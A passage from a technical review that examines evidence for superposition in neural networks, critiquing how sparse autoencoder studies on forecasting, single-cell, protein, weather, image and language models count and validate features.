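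However, the success of a linear model shows that a forecaster can do without many features, and PatchTST may still have learned many. The one-layer models' errors were nearly identical to those of the published three-layer models on Weather and Electricity, but 5–8% higher on Traffic and up to 16% higher on one ETT dataset. Yıldırım attributes the larger gaps to the lack of tuning for each dataset. This is plausible, but the better models might also use more features.

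The apparent absence of superposition in the feed-forward layer is weak evidence about the residual stream, the vector that carries information from one part of a transformer to the next. Superposition is most likely in the residual stream, which here has as few as 16 dimensions and is half as wide as the feed-forward layer. Yıldırım also reasons that superposition should be weakest in the wider layer, yet treats its apparent absence there as informative about the whole network.

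The claim in Yıldırım's title may still be right. Supporting it would require either a count of the useful features that doesn't come from the SAE or a test that has been shown to detect superposition in a similar model.

### SAEs that fit a linear model equally well

Liu and Xie (2026) also studied PatchTST in *TSAE*, training five SAE designs with 2,048 latents each on its segment representations. They chose settings that kept about 190 to 310 latents active, far more than the L0 of 0.3 to 10.4 in Yıldırım's main experiments. The two studies examined different parts of the network, but they also chose very different levels of sparsity, so neither study's L0 measures k.

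Liu and Xie included the kind of control that the amplification test lacked. They selected latents that tracked visible properties of a series, such as its slope, and compared the effect of deleting each one with that of deleting another latent that fired about as often. For latents shared between variables, deleting the selected ones shifted the forecasts 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as deleting the controls. For latents reserved for a single variable, the ratio was 3.0 on one dataset but only 1.1 and 1.3 on the other two. They used one SAE per dataset and 12 samples per latent, so the ratios are more illustrative than precise. The ratios suggest that some latents matter to the forecast, which is compatible with either view of superposition.

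In their tests on one ETT dataset, all five SAE designs reconstructed DLinear's internal representation so well that the forecasts changed by less than 1% of their variance. For PatchTST the change was between 0.5% and 1.1%. DLinear has no nonlinearity to filter out interference, so if its features were independent, it would gain nothing from overlapping directions. Because SAEs with thousands of latents fit DLinear anyway, their success on PatchTST is not evidence of superposition in that model.

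### The Chronos forecasters

Chronos is a family of much larger forecasters, trained on many kinds of series so that they can forecast new ones without further training. This variety makes superposition more likely, because a pattern that matters for one kind of series may be absent from most others. Yıldırım contrasts the apparent lack of superposition in PatchTST with two studies that found interpretable latents in Chronos models.

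*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) trained TopK SAEs on Chronos-T5-Large, which has 710 million parameters and a width of 1,024. Each SAE had 8,192 latents, with 64 active at a time. The share of latents in use was 4.8% (about 390) in an early layer of the encoder, 23.3% (about 1,900) in the middle and 54.0% (about 4,400) at the end. If these were feature counts, the early layer would hold fewer features than dimensions and the other two layers would hold more.

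Mishra used artificial series to sort the latents into ten named concepts. In the last encoder layer, 1,439 latents were labeled "seasonality" and 1,097 "upward level shift". These numbers are unlikely to be feature counts. Some of the latents may respond to different periods or sizes of shift, but an SAE can also divide one continuous feature among many latents, as Michaud and colleagues showed for a circle. At all three layers, more latents received a label than were in use. The number labeled and the number in use probably come from different data, which is another reason not to take either as the number of features.

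Mishra also deleted latents one at a time and measured the change in CRPS, an error score for probabilistic forecasts. All 392 deletions raised the error, which Mishra takes as confirmation that every tested latent is causally relevant. But Mishra compared each result with the original model, not with the model running on an intact SAE reconstruction, so each measured effect includes the error that the reconstruction itself adds.

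In the largest set of deletions, this damage may account for nearly all of the effect. Deleting one latent at a time, for 200 latents in the last encoder layer, raised the error by an average of 2.37 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Two hundred different features are unlikely to be so equally important. When Mishra deleted the latents cumulatively, the error stayed flat, at 3.59 near the start and 3.58 at the end.

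In the middle layer, by contrast, one deletion raised the error by 38.6, about 30 times the median, and a constant reconstruction error can't explain such a spread. But deleting 64 latents together led to a total error of only 25.3. Each test used only four sampled forecasts per series, so some of the extreme values may be noise.

The other study, *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* (Divo, Kraus and colleagues, 2026), found sparse latents in Chronos-2 that match coherent patterns over time. *TimeSAE* reports similar success with another large forecaster, MOMENT-1-large, where an SAE with 99.9% of its latents inactive explained 79% of the variance. These results make it plausible that large forecasters have many interpretable directions, but they don't establish that the directions outnumber the dimensions. The contrast with PatchTST could come from differences in the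 models, their training data or the SAE settings.

### Single-cell models

Geneformer and scGPT are trained on the gene activity of tens of millions of individual cells. In theory, they are good candidates for superposition, because cells have thousands of genes and many biological processes run only in certain cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained TopK SAEs on every layer of both models, with 32 active latents and dictionaries four times as wide as the model's layers.

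Kendiukhov reports "massive superposition" in both models, based on singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular axes along which the activations vary most. In Geneformer, 99.8% of the latents had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with each of the top 50 axes.

A layer without superposition would give nearly the same result. Suppose Geneformer had 1,152 perpendicular features in its 1,152 dimensions. The squared similarities between one axis and all the features would add up to 1, so at most two features could have a similarity above 0.7 with that axis. Fifty axes could match at most 100 features, which leaves at least 91% unmatched. The unmatched share could easily be higher, because the main axes of variation usually mix many features.

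Kendiukhov also reports that Geneformer represents 82,525 features in 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70. This ratio divides the total number of latents across 18 layers by the dimensions of only one layer. Within each layer, the ratio is about 4, as in scGPT, mostly because Kendiukhov chose dictionaries with 4 latents per dimension and almost every latent fired at least once.

The biological tests are more informative. Between 29% and 59% of the latents in each layer matched known groups of genes. Kendiukhov also deleted 50 well-annotated latents, one at a time, from one layer of Geneformer. The model's output changed more for genes linked to the deleted latent than for other genes, by a median factor of 2.36. The same test on scGPT gave a factor of 0.98, so the effect was not specific to the linked genes. Kendiukhov had to give every gene the same artificial activity level in the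 scGPT test, which may explain the failure.

The most demanding test used cells in which experimenters had suppressed a single gene. Some of these genes make transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If Geneformer had learned this regulation, suppressing a factor should affect latents linked to the genes it controls. Suppression changed at least one latent for 92 of the 100 genes, but only 3 of the 48 transcription factors tested (6%) gave a response that matched their known targets, below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the threshold for success.

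Retraining the SAEs on cells from more tissues raised the count from 3 to 5, and Kendiukhov concludes that the model, not the SAE, is the bottleneck. An earlier analysis of attention also found that both models capture which genes are active together more than which genes control others. However, the retrained SAEs had the same design, size and L0 as the first ones. If those settings keep an SAE from learning rare features, both sets would miss them. A simple classifier trained on the activations could help separate the two explanations. If it predicted a factor's targets where the latents did not, the activations would contain information that the SAE had missed.

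### Protein and genomic models

Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences, and researchers can compare their latents with databases of known protein structures and functions. SAEs trained on the ESM family have produced latents for binding sites, structural motifs and whole functional regions. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, concludes from this work that these models store concepts in superposition. It describes superposition as individual neurons encoding several concepts, but neurons can do this without superposition.

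Researchers choose the SAEs' sizes, so the sizes don't settle the question. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) uses 10,240 latents for a small ESM-2 model, 32 times the model's width of 320. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an SAE with 16,384 latents, 6.4 times its model's width of 2,560.

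For the larger model, a group of GPT-5 agents wrote a biological description for each of the 16,384 latents. Because this procedure describes every latent, it doesn't show which ones are meaningless. One would have to check whether the descriptions predict when the latents fire on new proteins, and do so better than descriptions of neurons or random directions. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) applies a more specific control to ESMFold, a model that predicts how proteins fold, by checking whether latents that appear to represent structure merely follow the type of amino acid.

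*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) evaluates SAEs by their effect on the model's output. SAE reconstructions of ESM-2's activations largely preserved ESMFold's predictions for 17 proteins. This is a stronger test than reconstruction error alone, because ESMFold has to use the reconstructions. But the synthetic experiments showed that a dictionary with the wrong directions can also pass it.

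*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) reports latents in a small DNA model for the four DNA letters and for transcription factor binding sites. When a letter latent fired, its letter was usually present, but some of these latents missed many occurrences of their letter. The letters are the model's input, so this is close to a test with known features. Missed occurrences would be expected if more specific latents had absorbed part of a letter's role, although the paper attributes the variation to the complexity of genomic sequences. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) mentions similar results for the larger DNA model Evo 2, including latents that correlate with the coding and non-coding parts of genes.

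### Weather models

Some of the best-controlled evidence comes from GraphCast, a weather model developed by Google DeepMind that represents the atmosphere with a 512-dimensional vector at each of 40,962 points around the globe. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained TopK SAEs on GraphCast and used human-labeled maps to search for latents that detect three kinds of weather event. Their main SAE had 4,096 latents and an L0 of 32.

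For tropical cyclones, the best latent reached an F1 score of 0.48 and the best neuron reached 0.01. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, the best neuron reached 0.30, better than one of the SAEs and worse than the rest. For blocking events, in which a stationary pressure system blocks the usual flow of weather, no latent in any SAE scored above 0.1.

The labels also give an estimate of a firing probability that doesn't depend on an SAE, which the other studies lack. Only about one point in 10,000 lies within a cyclone. In the earlier two-feature example, a feature this rare can share a dimension with another that is almost 10,000 times as important. So if GraphCast has more than 512 useful features, cyclones are among those most likely to be in superposition.

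The contrast between 0.48 and 0.01 doesn't confirm this, because it shows only that the cyclone direction doesn't line up with a neuron. The failure to detect blocking is also hard to interpret. Rarity is an unlikely explanation, because the SAEs found cyclones, which are also rare. Blocking is defined by its persistence over days, while GraphCast makes each forecast from two states six hours apart, so the model may not need a separate feature for it. A linear classifier that could use all 512 dimensions would show whether blocking is readable at all, and how much of the information about cyclones the best latent captures.

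MacMillan and Ouellette included several other checks:

- **Random weights.** SAEs trained on an untrained GraphCast also had latents with daily and seasonal cycles, so such cycles are not evidence of learning. But those latents mostly responded to fixed regions of the globe instead of weather patterns.
- **Dictionary size.** Dictionaries with 2,048 or 4,096 latents detected cyclones best. MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that larger ones divide cyclones into regional types.
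- **Steering.** Strengthening the cyclone latent during a forecast of Hurricane Ida made the storm stronger, and weakening it made the storm weaker. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so, unlike in Mishra's deletions, it could not distort the result. Moderate changes kept wind and pressure in a physically realistic balance, but a 50% increase made the storm grow out of control.

The steering result shows that the direction influences the forecast, but not that it is the only correct direction, and a later study gives reason to doubt that it is. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five SAEs on the same layer from different random starts. The F1 score of the best cyclone latent ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the second-best ranged from 0.03 to 0.31. The latent that best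 matched a cyclone's position did not always best match its pressure pattern. If all five dictionaries had recovered a single cyclone feature, their scores should have been closer.

The same study argues that the overall organization is stable even though individual latents are not, because each property of a cyclone is spread over several latents in every SAE. For position, however, the study's measure would indicate such a spread for almost any data. It takes the four best latents and calculates how evenly their scores are distributed, from 1 (all in one latent) to 4 (perfectly even). In one SAE, the best latent had an F1 of 0.51 and the next three had only 0.20, 0.19 and 0.15, yet the measure still came to 3.1.

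### The domains side by side

Applying the critical-width formula to these models with the dictionary size as n and L0 as k would give the same results whatever the networks had learned, because researchers fixed both numbers before training the SAEs. The critical widths would be 155 for GraphCast (actual width 512), 159 for Geneformer (1,152), 133 for scGPT (512), 311 for Chronos-T5-Large (1,024) and 355 for the larger protein model (2,560), so every layer would be well above its critical width.

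The predictions in the table therefore depend on what each kind of data is likely to contain:

| Domain | Evidence on n and k | Width | What the theory predicts | Finding | Could the test have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, PatchTST (Yıldırım) | None on n; L0 of 0.3–10 depends on λ | 32–256 | Superposition only if useful, sparse features outnumber the neurons | Dictionary size hardly affects forecasts | Barely, because many of the forecasts depend little on the layer |
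| Forecasting, Chronos-T5-Large (Mishra) | About 390–4,400 latents in use; L0 fixed at 64 | 1,024 | Superposition if the varied training data contain many rare patterns | All deletions raise the error, a few by far more than the rest | Unlikely, because reconstruction error counts towards every deletion |
| Proteins, ESMC | None on n; L0 fixed at 64 | 2,560 | Superposition likely, since proteins have many rare properties | Descriptions for all 16,384 latents | No, because every latent receives a description |
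| Single cells, Geneformer and scGPT (Kendiukhov) | Latents in use simply follow the dictionary size; L0 fixed at 32 | 1,152 and 512 | Superposition likely, unless genes that act together make many features redundant | 99.8% of latents unlike the main axes; 3 of 48 transcription factors match their targets | No for the axes; yes for the transcription factors, and most did fail |
| Weather, GraphCast (MacMillan and Ouellette) | Cyclones at one point in 10,000; none on n; L0 fixed at 32 | 512 | Cyclones share dimensions if useful features outnumber 512 | Latents for cyclones and atmospheric rivers, none for blocking | Yes as a test of the latents, and blocking failed; it does not test superposition |

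## Comparing the prediction with reports from image and language models

Researchers first proposed superposition to explain image and language models, and much of the field came to assume that these models rely on it heavily. In October and November 2026, several researchers challenged that assumption, arguing that the neurons of modern networks are far easier to interpret than superposition implies.

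The answer may depend on where in the network one looks. A transformer's residual stream holds one vector for each token, and every attention layer and MLP layer reads from it and adds its output back. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds its own fixed direction to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, has 5,376 dimensions in its residual stream and 21,504 neurons in each of its 62 MLP layers, or about 1.3 million in total.

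### The case for superposition

The residual stream is more crowded than the MLP layers. Gemma has 248 neurons for every dimension of the stream, so their output directions must overlap. The stream also has to carry everything that later layers use, such as the current token, its position and the topic of the text. Liu and colleagues' measurements of how loss falls with width also fit strong superposition better than its absence.

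*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes how this crowding creates useless or harmful connections between features. Features in different layers affect each other through the stream, and the strength of a connection depends on how much one feature's output direction overlaps with the direction another feature reads. In a narrow stream, even unrelated features overlap. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that never fired together across millions of tokens. They suspected interference but had no further evidence, so Turner and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer small enough to examine weight by weight.

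The other main argument is that dictionaries keep producing interpretable latents as they grow. Bricken and colleagues fitted up to 131,072 latents to 512 neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes dictionary size as a "knob" for how finely we see the model. That description is consistent with superposition, but also with an SAE that divides the same few features more and more finely. Peng and colleagues found that many latents persist as dictionaries grow, which favors superposition, though not conclusively.

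### InceptionV1 without mixed neurons

The case against superposition in neurons begins with InceptionV1, an image classifier in which researchers found some of the best-known polysemantic neurons, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributed these findings to flaws in the architecture that made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools that made the neurons seem harder to interpret than they were. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped discover the original examples.

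He retrained the network with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. With the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He also reinterprets a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had thought the network stored the car feature across the dog neurons for later neurons to recover, but he now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons.

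The last layer of the original InceptionV1 is a weak test for superposition because it has 1,024 channels, and a linear classifier uses them to choose among 1,000 classes. The network could give every class its own channel and have 24 left over. The earlier layers are a stronger test, and Cammarata describes those as broadly legible too.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts instead of combining unrelated things. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car. Whether this counts against superposition depends on how one defines a feature. If a network has fewer channels than the 1,000 classes but still tells them all apart, the class directions can't all be perpendicular. The network might represent a sports car by combining a "car" neuron with several others, which Cammarata would call ordinary composition.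 Under the definition used by Prieto and colleagues, the classes would be in superposition if a decoder could recover them, even though a person could label every neuron.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an older image network, with the principal components of its activations, and found that the components were more complete and easier to interpret. This suggests that AlexNet's features don't line up with its neurons. It isn't evidence that AlexNet has more features than dimensions, because principal components are perpendicular and no more numerous than the neurons.

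### Sparse and predictable neurons in language models

Early studies found few interpretable neurons in language models. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' study scored 0 out of 14 on their interpretability rubric, and a 2023 OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata's preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B found very different results. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and reports that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

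Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its role to related cases as it learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the combination arbitrary. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes, because weak activations tend to add related topics. He warns against treating the percentages as precise.

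*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study from Goodfire, has more specific measurements. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs ("experts").

**Sparsity.** Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts on each token and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

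To identify a neuron's roles, researchers traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were polysemantic.

**Predictability.** AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, which is easier than distinguishing them from similar passages. In a stricter test, simulated activations replaced the real ones where the neuron fires strongly. This undid 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off.

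In a reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the sparsity test to 23 open models with the same limit of 2.9% on the rise in loss:

| Dense model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

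Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, still well above the 7.8% in Goodfire's model. Part of the difference arises because Goodfire's count excludes an expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. Including that expert raises the share to about 18% under their rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model.

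Two other studies favor neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used the neurons to trace circuits. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at neurons' outputs rather than the inputs that activate them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated, but it contributes the word "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

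This last result is more relevant to superposition than a count of triggers. A neuron's output always lies along the same line, so a neuron that represented two unrelated features would usually add some of both whenever it fired. However, a feature could also be spread so thinly over many neurons that it would not stand out in any single neuron's output.

### Computing with overlapping features

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a well-trained transformer near full capacity to fit extra features into its residual stream by letting their directions overlap, but she doesn't expect it to compress features this way in its MLP layers.

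One of her reasons is that if features overlapped in both the stream and the neurons, each step would add to the interference from the last. Shi and colleagues describe a result that partly supports this. For certain families of sparse on-off tasks, a network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. Computing in superposition therefore takes more width than storage, but the result doesn't rule it out.

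Evidence from toy models is mixed. One network seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and the advantage vanished without that mixing. *Computation in superposition* studied a network that had to recognize valid pairs of first and last names. Some of its neurons used the predicted overlapping code, while others used a strategy without superposition.

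Linsefors also argues that there is much more need for compression in the stream, which agrees with the numbers for Gemma. She thinks correcting the errors from overlapping neurons is probably not worthwhile. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) offer evidence against this second claim in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. In theory, a network computing in superposition should correct errors differently along feature directions than along arbitrary ones. They tested this by disturbing residual-stream activations, and found that the activations were robust to small disturbances. This doesn't refute Linsefors's position, because such robustness could help a network correct errors in a crowded stream even if its neurons didn't overlap.

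Her remaining reason comes from VPD, a method by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) that splits a network's weights into simpler components. VPD found fewer live components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the network computed more features than it has neurons, one would expect more components. But this count, like a count of SAE latents, will be too low if the method misses rare components.

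### Clean neurons can coexist with superposition

Suppose a layer has two neurons and three on-off features. Feature 1 raises neuron 1 by 1, feature 2 raises neuron 2 by 1, and each occurs on one input in 100. Feature 3 occurs on one input in 10,000 and raises both neurons by 0.7. About 99% of the inputs that activate neuron 1 contain feature 1, so anyone labeling the neuron would say it represents only that feature. Yet every combination of the three features produces a different pair of activations, so a decoder could recover all three features from the two neurons' activations.

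The usual tests would miss feature 3 because it barely appears among the neurons' strongest activations, and deleting it would hardly change the average loss. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* raises a similar possibility about SoLU, an activation function that made neurons easier to interpret. SoLU might have created two tiers of features, some aligned with neurons and others that have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active.

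The 2.9% rise in loss in Goodfire's test may also be more serious than it looks. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, suggests converting such losses into the training compute that a model would need to do equally well. By the published scaling curve for the Chinchilla models, a 2.9% rise for a model with 70 billion parameters is equivalent to training with about a quarter of the compute. SAEs did worse, as Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of 2024 usually left a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute.

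Clean neurons are even less informative about the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, or 53 for each dimension of the stream. No decoder could recover that many independent strengths from the stream at once, so many neurons must contribute to the same features, or later layers must erase much of what earlier ones wrote. Either way, the number of neurons isn't the number of features in the stream, and labeling each neuron doesn't reveal what those features are.

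The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that the original goal of interpretability research was to anticipate unexpected behavior in unfamiliar situations. A neuron that seems to have a single role on ordinary text could have another on inputs that rarely occur there.

### SAEs on random networks

Evidence from SAEs also needs controls. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the risk of false findings with a famous brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They propose testing each finding against explicit alternatives, such as a network that has learned nothing.

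Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared TopK SAEs trained on the residual streams of several versions of Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version of each model was fully trained. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. They also tested the models' original weights from before training. As a control, they fed random noise to the trained model in place of the embeddings.

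A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge where each latent fires. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the small models. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random networks.

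The trained and random models did differ in the variety of tokens that activated each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of abstract features. In the random models, most latents in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens.

Those latents may reflect real features of the input. Pythia-6.9B embeds more than 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, so even random embeddings put tokens into superposition, and an SAE may recover them as single-token latents. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs might be describing a random network faithfully. Their control shows that a high interpretability score is not evidence of anything the network learned, but it doesn't show that SAEs invent structure.

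### SAEs with directions close to random

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has a width of 2,304, under three restrictions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents keep their random initial directions.
- **Near-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
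- **Frozen encoder.** The directions in which the latents read stay random, and the SAE learns only thresholds and the decoder.

The near-frozen SAEs almost matched the fully trained ones. Their interpretability score was 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and their accuracy at detecting a concept with a single latent was 0.69 against 0.72. On a test of targeted edits, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

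A latent can move far from its starting direction and still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to it, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. For any target direction, the closest of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.1. A latent that starts there can reach a similarity of 0.68 to the target while staying within the 0.8 limit. A near-frozen SAE can therefore learn a rough version of many features.

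The fully frozen decoder is a stricter baseline, and it did worse on some tests. At an L0 of 160, it explained 58% of the variance, compared with 79% for the near-frozen SAE and 85% for the trained one. Its editing scores were 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 after full training. But at an L0 of 225, it matched the trained SAE at detecting concepts with one latent, so that test provides little evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions. With so many latents, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs.

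### Agreement between random starts

If an SAE finds the network's features, another SAE trained from a different random start should find them too. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. Each had 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if its cosine similarity with some latent there was at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

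Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to compensate for the fact that unstable latents activate less often. Unstable latents mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

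This test can detect failures that the others miss. On a randomly initialized GPT-2, few latents were stable, although the latents' descriptions could still score well. The test should also detect near-frozen SAEs, because two latents from different starts that each reach a similarity of 0.68 with the same feature, but are otherwise unrelated, have a similarity of only about 0.46 with each other.

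The result for the random network could also be due to too high an L0. If the network's activations depend mainly on the current token, the true k is close to 1, far below the L0 of 64. In the synthetic experiments, too high an L0 could by itself prevent recovery. Repeating the comparison at several values of L0 would distinguish between the two explanations.

The stable latents are also the best evidence here for superposition in the residual stream. There were about 8,500 in 768 dimensions, or 11 per dimension. An SAE that used one latent for each sign of 768 perpendicular features would need only two per dimension. Still, several stable latents could describe parts of one feature, and all the SAEs could make the same mistake, such as absorption.

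Stability also depends on the SAE's settings:

| SAE on GPT-2 | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |

Lowering L0 made TopK SAEs more stable, but choosing the most stable setting would be risky, since too low an L0 mixes correlated features.

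*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a steeper decline in stability at higher L0. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at an L0 of 64, 56% at 128, and almost none at 256. The paper also uses statistics from a single SAE to predict which of its latents are stable. Six statistics together ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. The most useful statistic was how crowded a latent's neighborhood is. If this holds for other models, estimating stability would no longer require dozens of SAEs.

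### Features that are curves or subspaces

Some of the instability may come from assuming that every feature has one direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents ages, temperatures, days and colors as curves or curved surfaces. These shapes affect the model's output. Moving an activation gradually from the center of the "Wednesday" examples to the center of the "Thursday" examples changed the output smoothly.

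An SAE can represent such a feature with a few latents that span the whole subspace and fire together, or with many latents that each cover a small piece of the curve. For a circle, three latents spaced 120 degrees apart are enough if two can be active at once. If only one can be active, it takes 32 latents to keep the error within 10% of the radius and 315 to keep it within 1%.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this. Take a feature that fills part of a d-dimensional subspace at distance t from the origin, and let the SAE use at most s latents for it, with s below d. The number of latents needed for an error of at most ε is at least

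C × (t/ε)^((d − s)/s)

where C doesn't depend on ε. With s = 1, halving the error doubles this minimum for a two-dimensional feature and quadruples it for a three-dimensional one. Allowing d latents at once removes the need for splitting, but a penalty on total activity still favors extra latents.

Dalili and Mahdavi propose an SAE that learns whole subspaces instead of single directions. In the language model Mistral-7B, 77 latents of a standard SAE responded to the names of months, but only eight groups of the proposed SAE did. One of those groups contained the complete ring of months in calendar order. The proposed SAE's reconstruction was less accurate than the standard SAE's.

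Real SAEs seem to mix the two strategies. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution, where many redundant latents fire for each point and few have a clear role. In synthetic data with known curves, the SAE captured each curve best with about four active latents, which matched the number of curves active at once. With fewer active latents, the curves broke into pieces shared among unrelated latents, and with more, the SAE showed dilution.

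Two SAEs can also represent the same curve or subspace with different latents, without either being wrong. A circle has no natural starting point, so different SAEs can divide it at different places. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this disagreement in synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had generic directions, and SAEs recovered them almost perfectly. The other 20 shared a two-dimensional subspace, and their latents reappeared in only about a quarter of the other SAEs. In GPT-2 as well, the unstable latents of different SAEs spanned similar subspaces.

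A feature that needs two dimensions has to count as two in the prediction of superposition. If a layer has 1,000 circular features and ten are active at once, k ln(n/k) is 46 when each circle counts as one feature. Counting each circle as two doubles both n and k, which raises the result to 92.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, raises a more basic objection. If a feature is a direction, moving further along it should make the same feature stronger. But Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks when added at four different lengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer toward one task but together steer toward an unrelated third. These results show that a direction's effect at one strength doesn't reliably predict its effect at another. Because Hewitt searched for these vectors, the results don't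 show that the model's own features behave this way on ordinary text.

### Measurements that could settle the dispute

The disagreement persists partly because each side measures different things in different layers. Most of the neuron studies examine MLP layers, while most of the SAE evidence here comes from the residual stream. Taking the same measurements in both places, layer by layer, would make the results comparable:

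| Measurement | If neurons are the features | If the layer superposes features |
|---|---|---|
| Stable latents per dimension | At most about two, close to the neurons' axes | Many more, mostly away from the axes |
| Units needed per token at equal loss | About as many neurons as SAE latents | Far fewer latents than neurons |
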